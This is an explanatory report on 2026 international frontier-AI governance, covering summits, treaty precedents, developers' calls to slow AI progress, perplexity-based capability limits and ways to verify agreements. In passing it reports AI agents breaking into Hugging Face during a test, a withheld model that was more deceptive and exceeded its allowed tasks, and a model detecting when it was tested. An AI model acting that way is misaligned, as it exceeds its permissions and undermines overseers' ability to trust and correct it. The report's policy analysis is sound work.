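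France partly avoided the problem at Évian. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France divided the results into nine declarations so that partner countries could choose which to back. All five partners endorsed the one on children's safety online. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also backed the statement with the paragraph on frontier AI, but India and Brazil did not. That paragraph is also vague, even though only the seven G7 members had to agree on it, so the number of governments cannot fully explain the vagueness.

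### Access before safety

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Many of these governments have little AI of their own and little influence over the technology. The United Nations panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Such governments may reasonably suspect that limits on releases would protect the countries that already lead in AI. China and the United States both court them with offers of cooperation and growth, and neither asks them to support limits. The Europeans showed at Évian that richer countries share this concern.

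The aims of access and safety overlap. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so countries where those languages are spoken need their own testers. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group, told a Geneva session that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to eTrade for all. Funding testing centres would serve both aims and might persuade poorer states to accept a common rule.

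### Disagreement about words and evidence

Governments also use the same words for different things. At the Geneva session on safe AI, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described an attempt to match national rules to one another automatically, which ran into trouble over the word "transparency". Under an international technical standard, it meant that a company had to be able to explain how its model worked, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A company could therefore meet one requirement and fail the other.

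This problem looks solvable. A Japanese official told the same session that a comparison of the Hiroshima code with a Southeast Asian framework found far more common ground than gaps. Costa Rica proposed that governments reach "minimal viable interoperability" before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. They would first agree on terms, risk categories and incident reports, and later start accepting one another's tests.

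Disagreement about evidence is harder to settle. Policymakers face what the United Nations panel calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel could not say with confidence how much AI raises the risk that terrorists start a pandemic, or how well existing rules work. In the earlier example, a government that expects damage of 150 and one that expects 400 will disagree about the limit even if both are honest and have read the same report.

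Leicht adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters. As evidence, he cites an American plan that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips, which drew surprisingly little protest from countries in the lower tiers. The G7's members, at least, now take AI more seriously, and they took up the order against Fable 5 within days. But their new interest led them to ask for access to the models, so greater awareness does not necessarily make agreement on limits more likely.

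### What a check would expose

A government that signs a limit will want to check that its rivals are keeping it, but the checks could reveal what those rivals most want to hide. Leicht points out that even a model's size or the computing power used to train it may be a strategic secret. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The United States is unlikely to accept such checks more readily. In June it would not let foreigners use Fable 5, and a foreign inspector might need to see far more than the model's answers.

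The General Assembly limited both the Dialogue in Geneva and the panel to non-military matters, which avoided the most sensitive part of this problem and probably made it easier for governments to attend. But the same model can find flaws in a bank's software and in an enemy's radar, so a civilian inspection could still expose a military secret.

### How long earlier treaties took

Three well-known treaties on dangerous technologies took between two and seventeen years from formal talks to entry into force.

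| Treaty | Formal talks begin | Opens for signature | Enters into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first American draft) | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (working group in Geneva) | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |

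The starting dates make two of the agreements look faster than they were. Ireland had proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the nuclear treaty took more than eleven years from then. Governments had begun discussing the ozone layer in 1982, which led to a convention in 1985 that required no cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. The Montreal Protocol took seven years from the start of those discussions.

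The causes of delay in 2026 also affected these treaties. The nuclear treaty moved fairly quickly once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, because it let them keep their weapons and stopped most other countries from getting any. The chemical treaty was slow partly because it needed inspections of military sites and private factories. The Soviet Union did not accept short-notice inspections until 1987.

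The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had several advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The United States had already banned the main ones in most spray cans, so its industry preferred a rule that also bound foreign rivals. American officials calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancers would more than cover the cost. Governments could measure production in tonnes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and could take effect once ratified by eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

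Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel. Negotiators could also copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, extra time to comply and low number of ratifications needed to take effect. But no substitute does everything a frontier model does without the danger, and a dangerous ability is harder to measure than a tonne of gas. The biggest difference is that the United States wanted the ozone treaty and does not want one on frontier AI. AI also matters far more to armies than the ozone-depleting chemicals did.

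AI also changes faster. The panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for the 25 months Montreal took, the tasks would become 12 to 76 times as long. A threshold that negotiators chose on the first day could be useless by the time the treaty took effect, and the computing power behind the models would also have grown. Montreal partly addresses this problem by letting its parties tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered through a vote that binds all of them, without another round of ratifications. An AI treaty could set its thresholds the same way if the leading states were willing to let others outvote them.

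### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the politics of AI make coordination "close to impossible" for now, and that rapid progress may come only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or a loss of control over an AI system. Such a shock can weaken vetoes and make inaction look worse than agreement. Because the opportunity soon passes, they want governments to prepare draft treaties, agreed red lines, ways to shut models down and safety institutes with formal emergency powers.

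One of their examples is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. By September governments had adopted two conventions, and the one on early notification of accidents entered into force in October, much faster than Montreal. However, both conventions dealt with what states do after an accident. A convention on the safety of the power plants themselves did not enter into force until 1996. If AI followed the same course, a crisis would quickly produce a duty to report incidents, while a rule on releases might take another decade.

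It is sensible to prepare for a crisis but risky to rely on one. If an open-weight model caused the crisis, copies would still be circulating while diplomats met. A crisis could also deepen distrust if each government blamed the other's developers. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that much depends on how leaders explain the event. Smaller shocks may not be enough. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, for instance, led to no treaty talks.

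The claim that coordination is close to impossible is strongest for a binding limit accepted by both the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves allow that some cooperation is possible on narrower matters. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account suggested that the two countries might work together on how to respond to incidents with open-weight models and how to report AI risks in the financial system.

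### Governing after deployment

Leicht, who wrote after the Paris summit, goes further and wants most work on international governance to shift to responding once powerful AI is in use. He expects several narrow agreements, each responding to a specific problem such as a cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of the United States, China and Russia. He admits that the deal did not last and that hurried agreements can be bad.

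His best argument is about timing. Negotiators who start with deepfakes may find two years later that their governments care about jobs or weapons, and that heads of government no longer trust a compromise their officials reached with other concerns in mind. The EU's AI Act nearly failed this way when AI became politically important during the negotiations. Events in 2026 fit this pattern, since one American order in June made access a main subject at Évian.

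But an agreement reached after a model is deployed is too late to decide whether to release it, and published weights can't be recalled. The Iran deal is also an odd example for the argument, because it was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb it did not yet have. Leicht calls the deal reactive because the world already knew what nuclear weapons could do. By that standard, a rule adopted after one dangerous model but before the next would also count as reactive, and most supporters of early rules would be happy with it. Leicht also wants workable proposals ready "in the drawer", so following his advice or theirs would require much of the same drafting over the next few years.

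### Starting without the two leaders

Middle powers could begin without waiting for the United States and China, as Macron's platform and Costa Rica's proposal both suggest. Canada opened talks on a ban on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, and the treaty entered into force 29 months later, in March 1999, without the United States, Russia or China. That was only four months longer than the Montreal Protocol took.

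However, each country in the mine treaty could keep its promise by destroying its own mines. A coalition of middle powers has few frontier models to hold back, so its main power is over access to its markets. The developer in the previous section would lose €10 billion a year in sales by leaving the EU. If other countries where it sells another €10 billion a year required the same tests, refusing the tests would cost it €20 billion a year, while taking them would cost no more than before.

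Leicht objects that middle powers have no leverage and that the leading states would see their efforts as a ploy to catch up. The first claim is too strong, because the United Nations panel reports that a single supplier holds at least 80% of the market at several steps in making advanced chips, and one of these suppliers is the Dutch company ASML. But the middle powers also depend on the United States. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands all joined Pax Silica in June, and many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, which makes it hard for them to threaten to ban those models.

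A coalition is therefore more likely to succeed with common tests and incident reports than with a joint ban on releasing a model. It could still draft text for a wider agreement. Ireland, a small country without nuclear weapons, began the campaign for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but negotiators agreed on a final text only after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

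## June to December 2026: developers ask for a coordinated slowdown

While diplomats met in Évian, Geneva and Shanghai, people who build frontier models began asking for limits on their own work. Some appeals were for compulsory testing, which would let a government block a dangerous release but would not limit the pace of research. Others were for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together later if they chose to. Still others were for an immediate pause in work on more capable models, a step Anthropic and OpenAI both reject.

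### From testing to a slower pace

The appeals grew out of a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that speed up the work further. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published early internal data on this in *When AI Builds Itself*.

The same month, Amodei called for compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If a developer trained a model with more than a set amount of compute, a qualified outsider would have to test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei based the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wanted to limit the government's power to those four risks and protect companies from political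 favouritism.

Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from picking the most lenient one. The order against Fable 5 had rested on export rules about foreigners. A law like this would instead tie such an order to an outsider's finding about the model, but it would not slow down training.

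In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", so people who saw no need to slow down yet could also sign.

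The signatories' personal comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown because progress had become drastically faster since the summer, as AI did more of the work of building AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He believed researchers could now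 learn a great deal from studying current models, and that even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so they can examine training as well as finished models. Under his proposal, developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

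According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Amodei's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. ABC News cautioned in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

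Some outside researchers want a pause now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough.

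| Appeal | What it asks for | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Compulsory outside tests and a government power to block a release | None on training |
| Employees' statement, July | Tools for slowing down together | None until someone uses them |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators, agreed limits on the rate of progress, talks with authoritarian states | Slower soon, without a halt |
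| Lifland, December | A pause, then negotiations with China | Stops at once |

### What one company could achieve by stopping

Developers use the logic of the race game to defend their refusal to stop alone. They argue that their rivals would carry on and that the only lasting effect would be to change who leads. In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

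Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B and both advance at the same speed. If A stops, the world's most advanced model stays the same for six months, until B catches up. A could then restart level with B. If B stops instead, A keeps advancing the frontier at the same speed. The argument against stopping alone therefore holds for followers and for a leader that is only two weeks ahead. A developer with a long lead can give everyone significantly more time, but it gives up that lead to do so. Anthropic partly accepts this in its scaling policy, where it promises to delay when it has a significant lead.

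The example also assumes that B's speed does not depend on A. But B copies A's methods and may train on A's answers, so B would probably slow down too if A did. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". However, A's customers and some of its researchers might move to B, which would speed B up. In Gan's model, too, rivals slow down when one developer does, but by less.

A company can take some measures alone almost without weakening its competitive position. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. It has also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A rival could not win the race by withholding these numbers, so fear of losing it is a poor reason for any developer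 not to publish them.

### Rules that companies could adopt themselves

Critics suspect that developers ask for laws instead of changing what they do. Anthropic has adopted a limit of its own, but a shorter one than it wants the law to require. Under this limit, its first on recursive self-improvement, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at improving later ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which makes Anthropic's own delay roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

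Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which at least falls within the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

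The gap between 14 days and 90 does not prove bad faith, because a developer in the race game can sincerely want everyone to follow a rule even if it would lose by following that rule alone. Anthropic also called its waiting period an experiment and a first small step.

Another objection is to the content of the laws that companies propose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI had published eight days before Anthropic's June proposal. OpenAI had worked out preemption, under which a federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, developers could escape state rules before anyone had built the system meant to replace them. Amodei's November essay avoids this problem because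 he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

Mowshowitz is less convinced by Amodei's "Race to the Top". By building leading models, Anthropic gives rivals a reason to hurry as well as an example to copy. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example, though with less influence. If Anthropic's practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them is a weak justification for the extra speed.

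Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that, even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. A common speed limit would tend to keep the leader in front. The limit may still be a good idea, but governments have good reason to write it themselves.

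In October Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul pledge in 2024, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. Amodei's account of hiring offers some support for this. If companies change their practices when recruits turn them down, they should also notice when experienced researchers leave. The danger is that the people most likely to leave are those who run the safety tests and object when a model fails. Their replacements may object less, and outsiders would lose informed witnesses, such as the employees who signed the July statement.

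Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's September essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). His resignation added to the pressure on both companies, though Amodei did not list it among his reasons for changing his mind.

### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for concerns about AI that he considered exaggerated. China's foreign ministry also rejected the call for a slowdown in mid-September. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, so neither government had ruled out all cooperation.

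Each country had reason to think that a slowdown would help the other. Suppose Chinese developers are 12 months behind American developers and both advance at the same speed. If only the Americans halve their speed, China catches up in two years. If both halve their speed, China never catches up, and it needs 24 months instead of 12 to reach the present American level. An American president would fear slowing down alone, and a Chinese leader could object even to an equal slowdown.

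Anthropic's publications give Beijing further grounds for suspicion. In a paper on the contest between the two countries, Anthropic wrote that tighter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. The company argued that this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. In November he still wanted the United States to maintain export controls while it sought coordination with China. Beijing could see this as a request to slow down from someone trying to ensure that China falls further behind.

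Amodei would reply that chip controls make a slowdown feasible, because a country with a secure lead can give up some of it to work on safety. That argument may persuade the US government, but it gives China no reason to join, and Lifland's plan depends on China joining. China might accept a cap on capability more readily than a limit on speed, because developers who were behind could keep advancing until they reached the cap. That would also make the cap harder for the United States to accept.

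### What the companies did that autumn

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, two weeks after Altman endorsed a slower pace. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

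This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release without a government order. It is weaker evidence of a slower pace, because the decision delayed OpenAI's next flagship by less than two months. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's announcement, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

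Anthropic released new flagships in November too, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That month it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Delaying it affects what the company will be able to build, not only what its customers can use.

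Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. At $83 a share, the offering raised about $81 billion, the most ever, the Associated Press reported. In September, Cheng (2026) had warned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and a company with public shareholders has more people to answer to if growth slows. But on the morning Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, its shares rose about 8% to $98.85, 19% above the offer price. Investors may have judged that 14 days would cost the company nothing, and their reaction to a year's delay is untested.

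### A limit on capability and the trouble with perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers would agree on a limit and move to a higher one only once they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

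Such a limit needs a measure that rival companies can share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

Given the first two words of "The nurse closed the door", a model has to predict the other three, one at a time. If it gives "closed" a probability of 1/16, "the" 1/2 and "door" 1/2, the product is 1/64. The cube root, used because there are three words, is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words 1/9, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/27, for a perplexity of 3. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which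 is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 1.10 for the better one.

Lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers might agree, for example, not to train a model below a perplexity of 3 on a shared set of texts until they could reliably detect when a model was hiding its plans. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a perplexity limit would track capability better than the compute thresholds in European and American law. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but was not sure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing.

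Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5, accepting that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

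The measure misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems by having it try tasks and rewarding its successes. The limit would apply equally to two models that both had a perplexity of 3 after pretraining, even if one was then trained for months to break into computers.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. It could, for instance, leave the kind of text used in the test out of the training data, so that the model kept predicting that text poorly while improving at everything else.

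Finally, a limit on pretraining would push developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. Their progress would then come from that stage, and each year outsiders could infer less from the official number about how dangerous the models were.

Kaplan still offered to work on shared measures, and Pachocki had proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. So the two chief scientists, who had both signed the July statement, disagree mainly about how much to rely on perplexity, rather than whether to measure capability. Anthropic's figures on how much AI research is done by AI could cover some of what perplexity misses, since they track the feedback that both companies fear most.

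## 2025 and 2026: research on how an agreement could be checked and enforced

A shared measure of capability is of little use if rivals cannot check each other's figures. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, but serious research on checking AI agreements began only around 2023. Most proposed methods for checking them start with chips.

### Counting chips

A model's weights are a file and its training methods are ideas, so both can cross a border unnoticed. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects, frontier training needs thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could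 therefore count new chips at a handful of factories before the chips are shipped.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. In a separate search for large sites, it located the buildings that house about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, although many may belong to small companies rather than secret projects.

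A count of chips shows how much computing a country could do. Inspectors need other methods to learn what the chips are doing.

### Checking a release and checking a training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its *Summary* (2026) separates three jobs: finding the chips, checking that they are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying the results of model tests. A limit on training depends mainly on the first two, while a rule on release depends more on the third. A public release is easy to see, so the dispute will be about whether the model passed its tests.

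Suppose several countries agree that no model may go on sale until it has passed a test for help with biological weapons. A developer could submit a cautious version, pass, and then sell a different one. To prevent this, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. They would later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the developer's servers. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights. But inspectors need a trustworthy way to read the fingerprint from a working server, or the developer can report the old one.

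*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why testing the product that customers use, though simpler, is not enough. Such tests miss uses that are not public, such as a large hacking operation or risky research inside the company. A dishonest developer may recognise the testers and give them a safer model. A model's answers also do not reveal its history, so testers may be unable to tell whether its safeguards were always weak or someone trained them away.

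Once a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors can check even less, because copies can run on equipment too small for them to monitor. Any check on an open-weight model therefore has to happen while the developer still has the only copy.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, break verification into four claims that a state has to prove to inspectors. It must show that it trained and ran its declared models as it says, that those models have the required properties, that its known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will lie about the claim that is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, their chance of catching a careful cheat is 30%.

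The researchers propose six separate ways to check all four claims. They leave open whether a government body or a third party should do the inspecting.

| Layer | Who checks, and how | What it can reveal | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chips log their own activity and inspectors analyse the logs | The fullest picture of what the chips did | Secure designs that rivals trust; some old chips may need replacing |
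| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Whether a cluster did only its declared work | Suitable devices, analysis software and small trusted clusters |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work and rerun samples of it | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for all the computing | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked data |
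| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches through protected channels | Any breach that staff know about | Little new technology, but results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Contradictions between accounts | Little new technology, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies use their own sources | Possibly anything, including hidden sites | Evidence that other countries can check |

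The third layer works like an audit. Suppose the power meters at a data centre indicate 100 units of computing in a month, and the developer declares three training runs. Inspectors rerun samples of those runs on trusted machines and calculate that the three runs needed 70 units in total. The developer then has to explain the other 30. To protect the developer's secrets, the inspectors' machines must be kept where neither side can tamper with them or copy from them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes such a scheme, with special hardware in data centres and one jointly verified data centre for the confidential calculations.

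Several weak verification methods can be strong in combination. If each has a 30% chance of exposing a breach and they work independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 51% with two methods and 88% with six. In practice the methods aren't fully independent. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

Baker and colleagues think that, with little preparation, states could start using staff reports and interviews, but they expect cheats to get around the technical layers of verification until researchers have made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, is somewhat more optimistic. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware, though others would need major investment in new equipment.

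Checks can also leak trade secrets or give one body too much power. Even a perfect check shows only that a developer obeyed the rule. If the agreed test for biological weapons is poor, a dangerous model can pass it without any cheating.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight published proposals into three tasks. The first is to prevent uncontrolled acquisition by having inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. The second is to find computing capacity outside the regime, using satellites, electricity records, informants and intelligence agencies. The third is to prevent escape from the regime, using inspectors and devices at monitored sites that would detect forbidden work and could stop it. Existing proposals give the third task the most attention.

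For each task, the paper looks for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute below which a measure stops working. Measures for the first and third tasks still work fairly well as the amount shrinks, because inspectors can track and monitor individual chips. As a last resort, governments can halt chip production or cut the power to a monitored site, but both steps assume that the government concerned cooperates.

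The search for hidden sites fails first. A site with about 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit) draws around 10 megawatts. In one test, software that examined satellite images found all the data centres in its sample above that size but none below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and are much more numerous. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

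Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could keep a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s hidden. Their figure of 10,000 H100s for sites that nobody is hiding is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

The number of chips matters because it affects how long a training run takes. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the amount at which the California and New York laws begin to apply, would take 10,000 chips about 289 days, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. Together, the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second.

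| Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time if the same model needs a third of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days |
| 1,000 | About 8 years | About 2.6 years |

If inspectors search a region every six months, a secret run of 289 days will be under way during at least one search, but a run of 96 days can start and finish between two searches. Because training methods keep improving, a run can become short enough to fit between searches even if nobody acquires another chip.

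### Where to set a limit on training

Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the strictest of the four proposals that set a limit. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

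The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the proposed agreement, and each could also carry out its own checks. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips. Inspectors would track new ones and would at first have constant physical access to monitored sites. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant features that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one, which would allow fewer inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in one place outside a monitored site.

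Calculations of training time support this low limit. With the chips in the example, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days on 1,000 chips, 289 days on 100 and about five years on 16. But satellites could not find a few dozen chips, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and spies. Sixteen chips could also complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, which would make it hard to enforce the duty to seek approval for the smallest monitored runs.

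Two of the other proposals would prohibit only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 chips 289 days. This higher limit is easier to police because a country would have trouble hiding a site that large, but it would also allow far more capable models.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist. They also concede that it would give up the American lead, might leak secrets and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these risks and drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. A government that worries mainly about criminals misusing released models would have little reason to accept them.

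### Limits on research

A cap on training compute loses its effect as researchers find better methods, so the MIRI draft would also ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Roughly half of the new methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

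Two facts make inspection easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The paper lists 28 possible measures, many of which have precedents. Inspectors from the signatory countries could work full-time inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. They could also demand inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these at any site, but no country has ever requested one.

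Other measures are not yet reliable. For example, an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, which would keep the rest of the code secret. But someone would have to ensure that the company showed it all the relevant code and could not trick it. AI systems may also be doing most AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. They are much easier to copy and hide than human researchers, though monitoring them raises fewer objections about rights.

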